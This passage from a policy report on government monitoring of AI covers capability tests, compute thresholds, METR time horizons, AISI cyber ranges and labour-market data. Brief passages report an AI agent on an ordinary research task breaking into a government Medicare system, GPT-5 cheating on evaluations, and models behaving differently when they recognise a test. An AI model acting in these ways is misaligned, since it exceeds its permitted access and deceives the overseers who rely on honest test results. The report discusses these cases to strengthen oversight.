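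With no further information, the government should not prepare, because the expected saving is $12 billion (10% of $120 billion) and preparing costs $20 billion. Preparing is worthwhile only if the chance of severe disruption is more than one in six (20 ÷ 120).

Now suppose the government can set up a monitor that gives a warning in 70% of the cases where severe disruption is coming, and a false alarm in 10% of the cases where it isn't. If 100 countries do this and severe disruption is coming in ten of them, seven of those ten receive a warning. Nine of the other ninety receive a false alarm. All sixteen countries that receive a warning prepare, at a total cost of $320 billion, and the seven facing severe disruption save $840 billion. The net gain is $520 billion, or $5.2 billion per country.

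The general formula, for a government that would not otherwise prepare, is

value = *p* × *d* × (*S* − *C*) − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*

where *p* is the chance of severe disruption, *d* the share of severe cases that the monitor detects, *f* the false-alarm rate, *S* the saving and *C* the cost of preparing. In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 7 − 1.8 = 5.2. The government should pay up to $5.2 billion for the monitor. One that never made a mistake would be worth $10 billion.

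The monitor is valuable because it changes what the government does. Preparing makes sense when the chance of severe disruption is at least one in six. That chance is 7 in 16 (44%) after a warning, so the government prepares, and 3 in 84 (3.6%) without one, so the government saves its money. Even a very accurate monitor would be worth nothing if its results could not change that decision.

| Change to the example | Value of the monitor |
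|---|---|
| None | $5.2 billion |
| The government acts on only half of the warnings | $2.6 billion |
| Warnings come so late that preparing saves $60 billion instead of $120 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Nobody acts on warnings | 0 |
| Preparing costs only $4 billion | 0 |
| The chance of severe disruption is 40% | 0 |
| The chance of severe disruption is 2% | 0 |

If preparing costs only $4 billion, the government should do it at once, because even the 3.6% chance of disruption that remains without a warning justifies the expense. It should also prepare regardless of what the monitor shows if the chance of disruption is 40%. If the chance is 2%, it should not prepare even after a warning, because most warnings would be false.

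The monitor has some value at any probability from about 3% to 37%. Its value is highest, at $10 billion, when the probability is one in six and the government could reasonably decide either way. The argument therefore depends less on a precise forecast, which nobody can give for AI. A finance minister who puts the probability at 5% and a labour minister who puts it at 30% should both want the monitor.

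The detection and false-alarm rates are harder to know, because no country has yet monitored AI during a severe disruption caused by it. The example also assumes that governments respond properly to warnings, which they often don't. Nine of the sixteen warnings in the example would be false, which could make officials slower to act on the next one.

### Objections

The most practical objection to government monitoring is that others already do this work. Payroll companies, universities and AI developers have produced most of the best evidence on AI and jobs, and a ministry that repeated their studies would waste money. But much of this outside work depends on data that a company can stop sharing. OpenAI brings academic economists onto its research team part-time, which gives them better access but makes them less independent. Whittlestone and Clark also note that projects at think tanks and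 companies can be short-lived. Only a government can require firms to answer questions and link the answers to tax records. Governments should spend their money on collecting what others cannot, and use outside results for the rest.

AI's economic effects may also be slow, which would make monitoring less urgent because governments could wait for ordinary statistics. If severe disruption were very unlikely, monitoring would not be worth paying for. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs, and the most valuable uses often required firms to reorganise jobs around AI, which takes time. But the same companies described reduced hiring, which ordinary statistics are bad at detecting among small groups such as new graduates. Governments also cannot tell a slow transition from the early part of a fast one without looking at adoption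 and capabilities. Monitoring that kept finding slow progress would still be useful, because it would give ministers grounds to turn down expensive programmes.

Others would rather spend the money on a safety net. Unemployment benefits help people however they lost their jobs, so nobody has to work out whether AI was responsible. This objection is right where a measure is cheap or useful in any case, as in the example where preparing costs $4 billion. But safety nets rely on measurement too. American states extend unemployment benefits when their unemployment rate passes a set level. And a programme for people who have lost jobs does little for people who were never hired, the main group affected so far. New graduates with no work history usually don't qualify for American unemployment benefits. Without data on hiring, a government could expand the programme generously and still fail to reach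 this group.

Monitoring could also encourage governments to regulate too early. An alarming chart from a ministry puts politicians under pressure to act, and a rule written for the AI of 2026 may be useless or harmful by 2028. But politicians also act when they know little, as Australia's plans for a regulator after the Medicare breach suggest. Good data can also support restraint. Employment figures, for example, are the best way to check a claim that Congress must act this month because AI has already caused mass unemployment.

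The worry about intrusion is harder to dismiss, because the least intrusive monitoring misses the most. The 2021 proposal would have protected companies' secrets, but it would not have covered the agent that broke into Medicare. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested in 2023 that the UK ask developers to tell it when they begin training very large models, and PM&C's review now recommends that the Australian government consider compulsory safety reports. Incident reports seem a reasonable compromise, since they reveal far less than a right to inspect everything would. Researchers in Denmark have shown how much economists can learn by linking existing registers of workers' records, although some countries would not accept registers that detailed.

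Capture means that an official body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to watch. PM&C's review recommends arranging secondments and staff exchanges with AI companies and encouraging those companies to do research in Australia. Officials would learn a lot this way, but they might hesitate to criticise a company that had trained them or might later employ them. Howell points out that developers and governments compete for the same scarce experts, so a public body that avoided all contact with industry would struggle to find staff. Capture is a serious risk of monitoring, but a government with no experts of its own depends even more on what companies tell it.

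Numbers can also give governments false confidence, because they cover only what somebody can measure. Howell, drawing on the economist Frank Knight, similarly criticises AI rules in Europe and the United States for dealing with quantifiable risks and ignoring uncertainty that nobody can quantify. Howell counted 767 uses of the word "risk" in the final text of the EU's AI Act, which mentioned uncertainty only when referring to legal uncertainty. Both that law and the American executive order of 2023 assumed that developers knew their systems' dangers. Howell argues that AI could produce surprises that no risk-management plan can anticipate, and that officials will need judgement and knowledge of particular industries as well as technical skill.

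The evidence on jobs somewhat supports the worry about false confidence. A minister who relied on the count of layoffs attributed to AI would have seen an emergency in May 2026 and almost nothing in October. A monitor can also mislead when it raises no alarm. In the worked example, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of severe disruption from 10% to 3.6%, so a government that took this to mean there was no threat would be wrong about once in 28 times. Publishing ranges and comparing several indicators would reduce the risk of being misled, but neither would reveal a kind of harm that nobody had thought to measure. Governments need other methods for that, such as horizon scanning.

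## How can a government find out what AI systems can do?

A developer leaves evidence of a new model's abilities long before the model harms anyone. The company buys chips and hires researchers, and its staff may publish some of their methods. It then trains the model, tests it, and often uses it internally before selling it. The last evidence comes from incidents. Earlier evidence gives a government more time to act, but it is a poorer guide to what a particular model can do.

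### Chips, spending and talent

Whittlestone and Clark expected that tracking the inputs to AI development could sometimes give earlier warning than test results. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, and it needs a site, a power connection and thousands of chips from a few suppliers. Officials can follow these preparations through planning applications, company accounts and trade records. Job advertisements and visas show where skilled workers are going.

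The most popular input measure has been training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Anyone who knows how many chips a developer used, how fast they ran and for how long can estimate it. For example, 30,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 96 days to do 10²⁶ operations. More compute generally meant a more capable model, so legislators wrote compute thresholds into law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶.

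Training compute has become a weaker guide to what an AI system can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and adds that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute used to train Claude.

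Any fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would have an equally capable successor at 10²⁶ in 2026 and at about 3 × 10²⁵ in 2027, well below California's line. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's figures bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶. Compute also limits how many experiments a company can run and how many copies of a model it can deploy, so it remains a good measure of who could do a lot with AI.

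Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss is better. It does not reflect what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises solving problems. According to figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137, so a government that tracked loss alone would have thought it more capable than o1.

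### Published research

Governments can also count research papers. Whittlestone and Clark suggested that a surge of papers on using AI to attack computers might prompt a ministry to spend more on defence. Counting works for topics on which researchers publish freely, but leading developers now keep many of their most valuable methods secret, so a fall in papers on a topic may mean that it has become commercially important. Outside researchers' papers are still useful for checking how others measure AI, and several have examined the best-known measure, the time horizon.

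### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, asks skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

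Here *p* is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*. The model may finish the task much sooner. *H* is the time horizon, the task length at which *p* is 50%, and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a horizon of four hours and *b* is 1, it succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons for 80% success, which would be one hour in this example.

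The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

### Extending the trend by a year

A doubling every 3.6 months means 3.3 doublings a year, or roughly a tenfold increase. If that continued, the horizon would reach some 270 hours by November 2027, nearly seven working weeks. The calculation assumes that:

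- progress continues at the same pace
- METR has timed people accurately
- a tenfold increase in length adds the same difficulty to a short task as to a long one
- models that do well on checkable tasks also do well in ordinary work
- a 50% chance of success is good enough.

The pace has changed before. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. If they doubled every seven months, the 2027 horizon would be about 90 hours. But the recent acceleration is not limited to METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four capability measures.

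Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR soon estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for one new model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours on a different set of tasks, which is close to the original forecast. A government should be slow to change its plans in response to one model's score.

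Errors in the human times affect the estimated time horizons more than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and at the current pace a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress. The re-analysis could not rule out that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

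The third assumption fails for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range, which supports the extrapolation, but testing a 270-hour horizon properly would mean paying people to work on single tasks for weeks.

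Capability tests are weakest as a guide to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies they succeed about half the time on three-hour tasks, a horizon roughly a tenth of METR's figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at 80% success, where horizons projected from capability scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam also discusses. OpenAI's success rate had doubled since March, so AI was also improving quickly at real work, though from a lower level.

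Other tests suggest that judgement is part of the difficulty. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of the six models tried on Epoch AI's own work met the standard the institute expects of employees. A labour ministry should therefore treat 270 hours as a projection for well-defined software tasks, not as evidence that AI will soon replace anyone whose projects take seven weeks.

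### The UK's simulated networks

A government can learn what AI systems can do by testing them itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. To test hacking ability, AISI builds a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model can attack without harming anyone. It then records how often the model takes over the network and how far the model gets when it fails.

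One cyber range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them.

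OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the next model to succeed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI saw GPT-5.5's hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A government therefore cannot assume that only models built for hacking need testing.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network followed many best practices in cyber defence and had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two models solved it the first time AISI tested them. The table combines these results with those in *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

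| Network | Model | Successful runs | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

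AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Zero Energy also had no active defenders. The results are strong evidence of what the models can do, but they don't show that a criminal with an ordinary subscription could do the same.

The tests were still useful to the government. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before its release. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical", a label it uses for models that can, among other things, carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI's results supported that rating, and the National Cyber Security Centre then told organisations to reassess their defences.

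AISI was less successful at forecasting this progress. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded even the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

### How tests can mislead

A test stops being informative once the best models pass it every time. The Zero Energy test took five months to build, and the best models passed it every time when it was first used. Testers can still compare models' cost and speed, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about 60% cheaper than its predecessor. But those comparisons would not show whether a later model could defeat a team of human defenders. An official testing body therefore has to start building the next test before models have passed the current one.

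Models can also behave differently if they recognise a test, or find a way to score well without doing the task. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked OpenAI's GPT-5 for these problems. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, found many cases of cheating, and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered questions privately, which it would not have done for an ordinary customer, and those answers made METR more confident in the results.

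Even accurate results in a simulation may not carry over to real systems. So British officials also used advanced models to search the government's own public code for flaws (DSIT and NCSC, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, 2026).

The largest gap in outside testing is that it mostly covers released models. Kaplan's article included data on three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the company's best public one, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At METR's doubling time, an internal model four months ahead of a company's public one would have a time horizon about twice as long.

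### What developers report

Developers can warn of a new ability before outsiders can test it. Before it released Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research AI does, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. That would be an important warning sign, but the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

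METR carried out an outside check of Anthropic later in the year. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Readers cannot fully check these conclusions because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

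A company can reasonably withhold evidence about its AI systems from competitors to protect commercial secrets, but this is a weak reason to withhold it from a government that can keep those secrets. Tax offices and medicines regulators routinely handle confidential company data. A government could require the full evidence and let the company publish a shorter version.

### Incidents and reporting laws

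Evidence from incidents arrives last, but it is often the hardest to dispute. In the Medicare breach, an AI agent with an ordinary research task broke into a real government system. Testers can miss such behaviour because they have to think of a scenario before they can test it. But officials learn about an incident only if somebody notices and reports it.

Several laws now require developers to disclose information about their AI systems. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the main state laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits that Illinois will require. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) covers three federal proposals. Each would set up federal evaluations and leave stronger state laws in place, but Congress had not passed any of them by early December.

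| Law or proposal | When it applies | What officials would see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025 for new general-purpose models | Notice of models above 10²⁵ operations, serious incidents, and documents on request; the European Commission can also test models |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
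| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, and incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar reports, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Results of federal evaluations |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Advanced models before release, because developers would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Work inside the companies, through resident government evaluators |

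The state laws rely heavily on developers' own accounts. California's summaries of internal risk are useful because they cover models that customers never see, but the law gives officials no general right to test those models. The EU can test models on its market, but its AI Act largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally. The MONITOR Act could have a similar gap, since a company might use a model for months before seeking approval to release it. Evaluators working inside the companies would see the most, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. If the time horizons METR measures kept growing at their current pace, they would increase 32-fold in that time.

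California's reporting law has a definition of a critical safety incident that mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so the Medicare breach might not have qualified. Even if it had, the report would have gone to officials in California, who would not necessarily have told Australia. To cover incidents like this one, a reporting law should include unauthorised access by an AI agent even when nobody is harmed, and require the developer to tell the affected government directly.

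### Is a customer's access enough?

Governments can still follow the general trend in AI capabilities with an ordinary customer's access, which is all that Whittlestone and Clark wanted them to have in 2021. METR's 27-hour figure comes from public models, and a labour ministry could test the same models on its own paperwork.

Testing AI systems as a customer is no longer enough for security. A customer could not have tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and afterwards would have run into the safeguards, which can hide what the model would do for someone who bypassed them. A customer also cannot test Anthropic's November model or find out which systems a company's agents have entered.

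The 2021 paper made an exception for companies to share confidential information about emerging security threats. Governments now need a version of that exception that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. At a minimum, officials should be able to test the most capable models, with safeguards off, before developers rely on them internally. Officials could run the tests on the company's own computers, so the company would not have to hand over the model or reveal how it was trained.

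## How can a government measure AI's effects on work and society?

Capability tests can show that an AI system is able to settle an insurance claim, but not how many insurers use it for that or what happened to the claims handlers. AI providers hold detailed records of how customers use their products, while employers, tax offices and statistical agencies know who has a job and what it pays. Hardly anyone can see both kinds of record, so governments have to work out AI's effects from sources designed for other purposes. The delays in the table are typical of the United States.

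| Source | What it shows | When it arrives | Main weakness for tracking AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business surveys | Which firms say they use AI | Within weeks | Answers depend heavily on the wording |
| Household surveys | Who has a job, wants one or has stopped looking | Within a month | Too few people in each occupation |
| Payroll companies' records | Hiring, departures and pay, often by job title | Within weeks, if the company shares them | Cover only that company's clients |
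| Official wage records | Jobs and pay at nearly all employers | After five months or more | Usually omit occupation |
| Online job adverts | Which roles employers want to fill | Within days | An advert may not lead to a hire |
| Layoff notices | Planned mass layoffs | Usually 60 days before the layoffs | Miss small cuts and hiring freezes |
| AI providers' usage logs | What customers use AI for | At once for the provider, later or never for others | Contain nothing about jobs |

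### Surveys and the meaning of "using AI"

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which runs every two weeks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has better data on jobs but much less on AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act* (2026), a bill known as the AWARE Act, lists things that BLS programmes were not designed to measure promptly, including employers' adoption of AI, workers' use of it, and its effects on tasks, hiring, hours and wages. Government Executive (2026) reports that in March 2026 a group of senators asked the agencies to add AI questions to existing surveys such as the Current Population Survey, the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate.

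Published rates of AI adoption differ widely. The Census Bureau's figure for late 2026 is 25% of American workplaces, while in Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives in four countries, around 70% of firms used AI. Both figures could be accurate, because the rate depends on what counts as use and how much weight large firms get.

Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 10 workers each and 10 firms with 1,000 workers each. Nine of the small firms and eight of the large ones use AI. A survey that counts every firm equally finds 17% adoption. A survey that weights firms by number of workers finds 74%, because most people work for the large firms. Neither figure is the share of workers who use AI, since a bank counts as an adopter even if only its fraud team uses it.

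The wording of a survey question also affects measured adoption. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks. A restaurant that used a chatbot to write job adverts could reasonably say no. The bureau then changed the question to cover any business function, and measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 17%. The jump would have looked like a boom in AI use to an official who didn't know the question had changed.

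Differences between surveys also make it hard to compare AI use across countries. The EU's annual survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees and asks about specific technologies, such as speech recognition. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks about AI in a more frequent business survey with its own wording. At a US Senate hearing in July 2026, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for standard definitions, as reported in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). When an agency has to change a question, it can ask the old and new versions side by side for a few months, so that users can tell how much of any change in the results comes from the new wording.

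Response rates for voluntary US labour surveys have also steadily declined, according to the Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder*. In the UK, the response rate for the Labour Force Survey fell to about 17% in 2023, and the statistics office temporarily stopped publishing its usual estimates. But a government can't replace household surveys with company records, because only surveys identify people who have given up looking for work.

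### Payroll records, vacancies and layoff notices

Payroll companies such as ADP have records only for their own clients, but official wage records cover almost every employer. The UK's tax authority receives them each time a firm pays its staff, and American states collect them quarterly. Most of these records don't include workers' occupations, so a hospital that replaced ten medical secretaries with ten nurses would appear unchanged. At the July hearing, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, urged Congress to add occupations to wage records.

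Job adverts can show a change before it reaches the payroll. The official US vacancy survey takes about five weeks to appear and breaks openings down by industry and region. Private firms that collect adverts from the web can count junior roles daily. However, some employers advertise jobs they aren't trying to fill, and others post one advert for twenty openings.

American employers with at least 100 workers must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, so a government can count these job losses before they happen. In 2025 New York began asking employers on these notices whether AI was a reason. According to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), no notice filed in the year after the change cited AI. Nationwide, Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed to AI 142,393 of the job cuts announced between January and November 2026, or 21% of the total.

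Companies may be more willing to mention AI to investors than on a state form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the New York question will achieve little until the state says clearly what counts and whether employers must answer. Connecticut has required similar information since October 2026. California will do so from July 2027 and will also publish a statewide summary every quarter. Unless these states define "because of AI" more precisely, they may learn little from the additional forms.

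### Usage logs

AI providers record each request, along with its time and the account that sent it, and software can sort the requests into tasks such as coding or translation. The Anthropic Economic Index is based on data of this kind. Usage logs are available much sooner than survey results and don't depend on anyone's memory, but each provider sees only its own customers. If a law firm switched from Claude to ChatGPT, Anthropic's data would show a drop in the firm's AI use and OpenAI's would show a rise, even if its total use hadn't changed.

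Even the combined logs of all providers would be an incomplete record of AI use. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, explain that people often use a model through another company's application. A provider may know that a legal research service sends it a million requests a day without knowing which law firms they come from. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run an open-weight model privately, which leaves no central record.

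Post-deployment monitoring means tracking AI systems once people are using them. Stein and colleagues want governments to connect information about which industries use a model, what people do with it, and what harm or benefit follows. For example, usage data might show that hundreds of employers screen job applications with the same few AI systems. A bias in one of those systems could shut the same applicants out of much of the job market, though each employer would see only its own rejections. The US Food and Drug Administration already monitors medicines in a similar way. It combines population data with doctors' reports of side effects, and can add a warning to a drug or withdraw it.

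### Linking AI use to jobs

Suppose an accountancy firm starts using AI heavily in March to check tax returns, and in September it hires 12 trainees instead of its usual 30. A usage log would show the increase in AI use, and payroll records would show the drop in hiring. With both kinds of record for thousands of firms, a statistical office could compare firms that started in March with similar firms that started a year later. If trainee hiring fell in each group soon after it started using AI heavily, AI would be a more likely cause than interest rates, which changed for all the firms at once.

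Linked records could also show whether hiring falls more at firms that hand whole tasks to AI than at firms where staff use it for help. They might help reconcile the two Danish studies, which both relied on self-reported AI use. Even with linked records, AI might not be the cause of a fall in hiring, since a firm may start using it because it already plans to shrink. The logs also don't include job titles, so a request to summarise a contract could come from a partner or a secretary.

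Privacy is the most serious objection, because people type medical details, complaints about their boss and unpublished plans into chatbots. Stein and colleagues suggest asking users to donate their data or analysing it in anonymised form. But a study of hiring doesn't need the conversations. The provider could send the statistical office each business customer's total monthly usage, broken down by broad type of task. The office could match the totals to payroll records by tax number, remove the number, and let approved researchers work on the result in a secure system. It would have to exclude very small firms, since the total for a business with two employees would reveal a lot about each of them.

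Companies also worry about trade secrets. A bank automating its call centre doesn't want rivals to find out, and an AI provider doesn't want its rivals to know which industries it has failed to reach. These are good reasons not to publish company-level data, but statistical offices already collect confidential sales figures from competing firms and release only combined totals. A leak would still be damaging, which is another reason to collect monthly totals instead of full logs.

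Both voluntary and compulsory access to company data have precedents in the UK. Payment companies voluntarily share aggregated data with the Office for National Statistics, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the office compel businesses to provide information.

### The Brussels indicators

In June 2026 the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute brought economists, civil servants and campaigners together in Brussels to rank possible indicators of AI's effect on work. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) reports the four that participants considered most important. Participants noted that these indicators vary greatly in how reliable they are and how well they isolate AI's effect.

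Junior vacancies are the quickest measure, because adverts appear before people are hired. They are also close to where researchers have found the clearest change so far. But a fall in junior adverts can have causes other than AI, and Palagashvili told senators that part of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out. Comparing junior with senior adverts in the same occupation helps, although firms often cut junior hiring first in any downturn. Employers can also start asking for three years' experience for what used to be an entry-level job, which lowers the count of junior adverts without changing the number of jobs.

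**Exposure and adoption by occupation** should be treated separately. Exposure ratings are available for every occupation, but the widely used ones from 2023 are out of date, and Goodger and Wierzbicka warn that people often mistake exposure for the risk of losing a job. Adoption is more informative, and a government could measure it every quarter with a large enough survey of workers. Because it measures AI use directly, it separates AI from other factors better than the other indicators do, but adoption data alone can't show whether workers gain or lose.

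**Changes in firm structure** include employing fewer trainees per manager and removing a layer of supervisors. Records that link workers to employers can reveal these changes, usually a year or more later. It is harder to tell which changes are due to AI, since firms also reorganise after mergers or bad years. Palagashvili proposes linking business surveys to data on actual hiring and wages, which would let researchers compare firms that use AI with similar firms that don't.

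**The labour share of GDP** matters for tax revenue, but it is a poor early warning sign. In the ADP data, the shortfall in young workers' employment was at most 1.2% of all jobs. If those workers earned two-thirds of average pay, the missing wages would be at most 0.8% of the wage bill. With output unchanged and workers receiving 60% of national income, the labour share would fall by about half a percentage point over three and a half years. Profits, oil prices and the business cycle can move the share by that much in one year.

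A government that can fund only two of these indicators should therefore choose junior vacancies and AI adoption by occupation. If junior vacancies fell mainly in occupations where AI use was rising fast, officials would have a reason to investigate within months.

### American proposals

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, by the research organisation GovAI, reviews six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. The bills mainly aim to collect better data and support training. Two of them, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, are in the table with later proposals. The other four are the Workforce of the Future Act, the AI Workforce Training Act, the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act and the Economy of the Future Commission Act. GovAI doubts whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify in advance the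 workers who will lose their jobs.

| Proposal | What it would collect | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Compulsory reports on layoffs, hiring, unfilled posts and retraining due to AI | Senate bill introduced in autumn 2025, House version in June 2026 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | AI questions in federal surveys, voluntary company data, and disclosure of AI's role in mass layoffs | Senators discussed it at the July 2026 hearing |
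| Workforce Transparency Act | Voluntary data on how people use AI | Introduced on 30 April 2026, referred to committee |
| AI DATA Act | AI questions in the Census business survey every quarter for ten years | Introduced on 10 June 2026, referred to committee |
| AWARE Act | BLS statistics on AI at work | House committee approved it on 25 June 2026 |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Compulsory annual reports from employers | Legislature passed it in June 2026; sponsors were still asking the governor to sign it in late August |

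The AWARE Act passed its committee by 19 votes to 14, largely along party lines, according to the CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts*. The bill would give the BLS up to 18 months after enactment to start collecting the data. The House then recessed in September until after the midterm elections, according to McDaniel (2026) in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

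No law expressly requires some of the main federal labour surveys, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026). The bill would give a firmer legal basis to the vacancy survey, the survey of how Americans use their time, and the surveys that follow people over many years. This would be useful because adding questions about AI to a survey is of little use if the survey is later discontinued.

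### Compulsory or voluntary?

The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, which OpenAI supports, shows what companies might accept voluntarily. Under the act, AI providers and their business customers could give the Labor Department data on AI use by task, place, age group and date. The data would have to be at least 91 days old and could not identify any employer. Providers could leave out anything their contracts define as confidential, and federal agencies could not hold it against them if they refused to take part.

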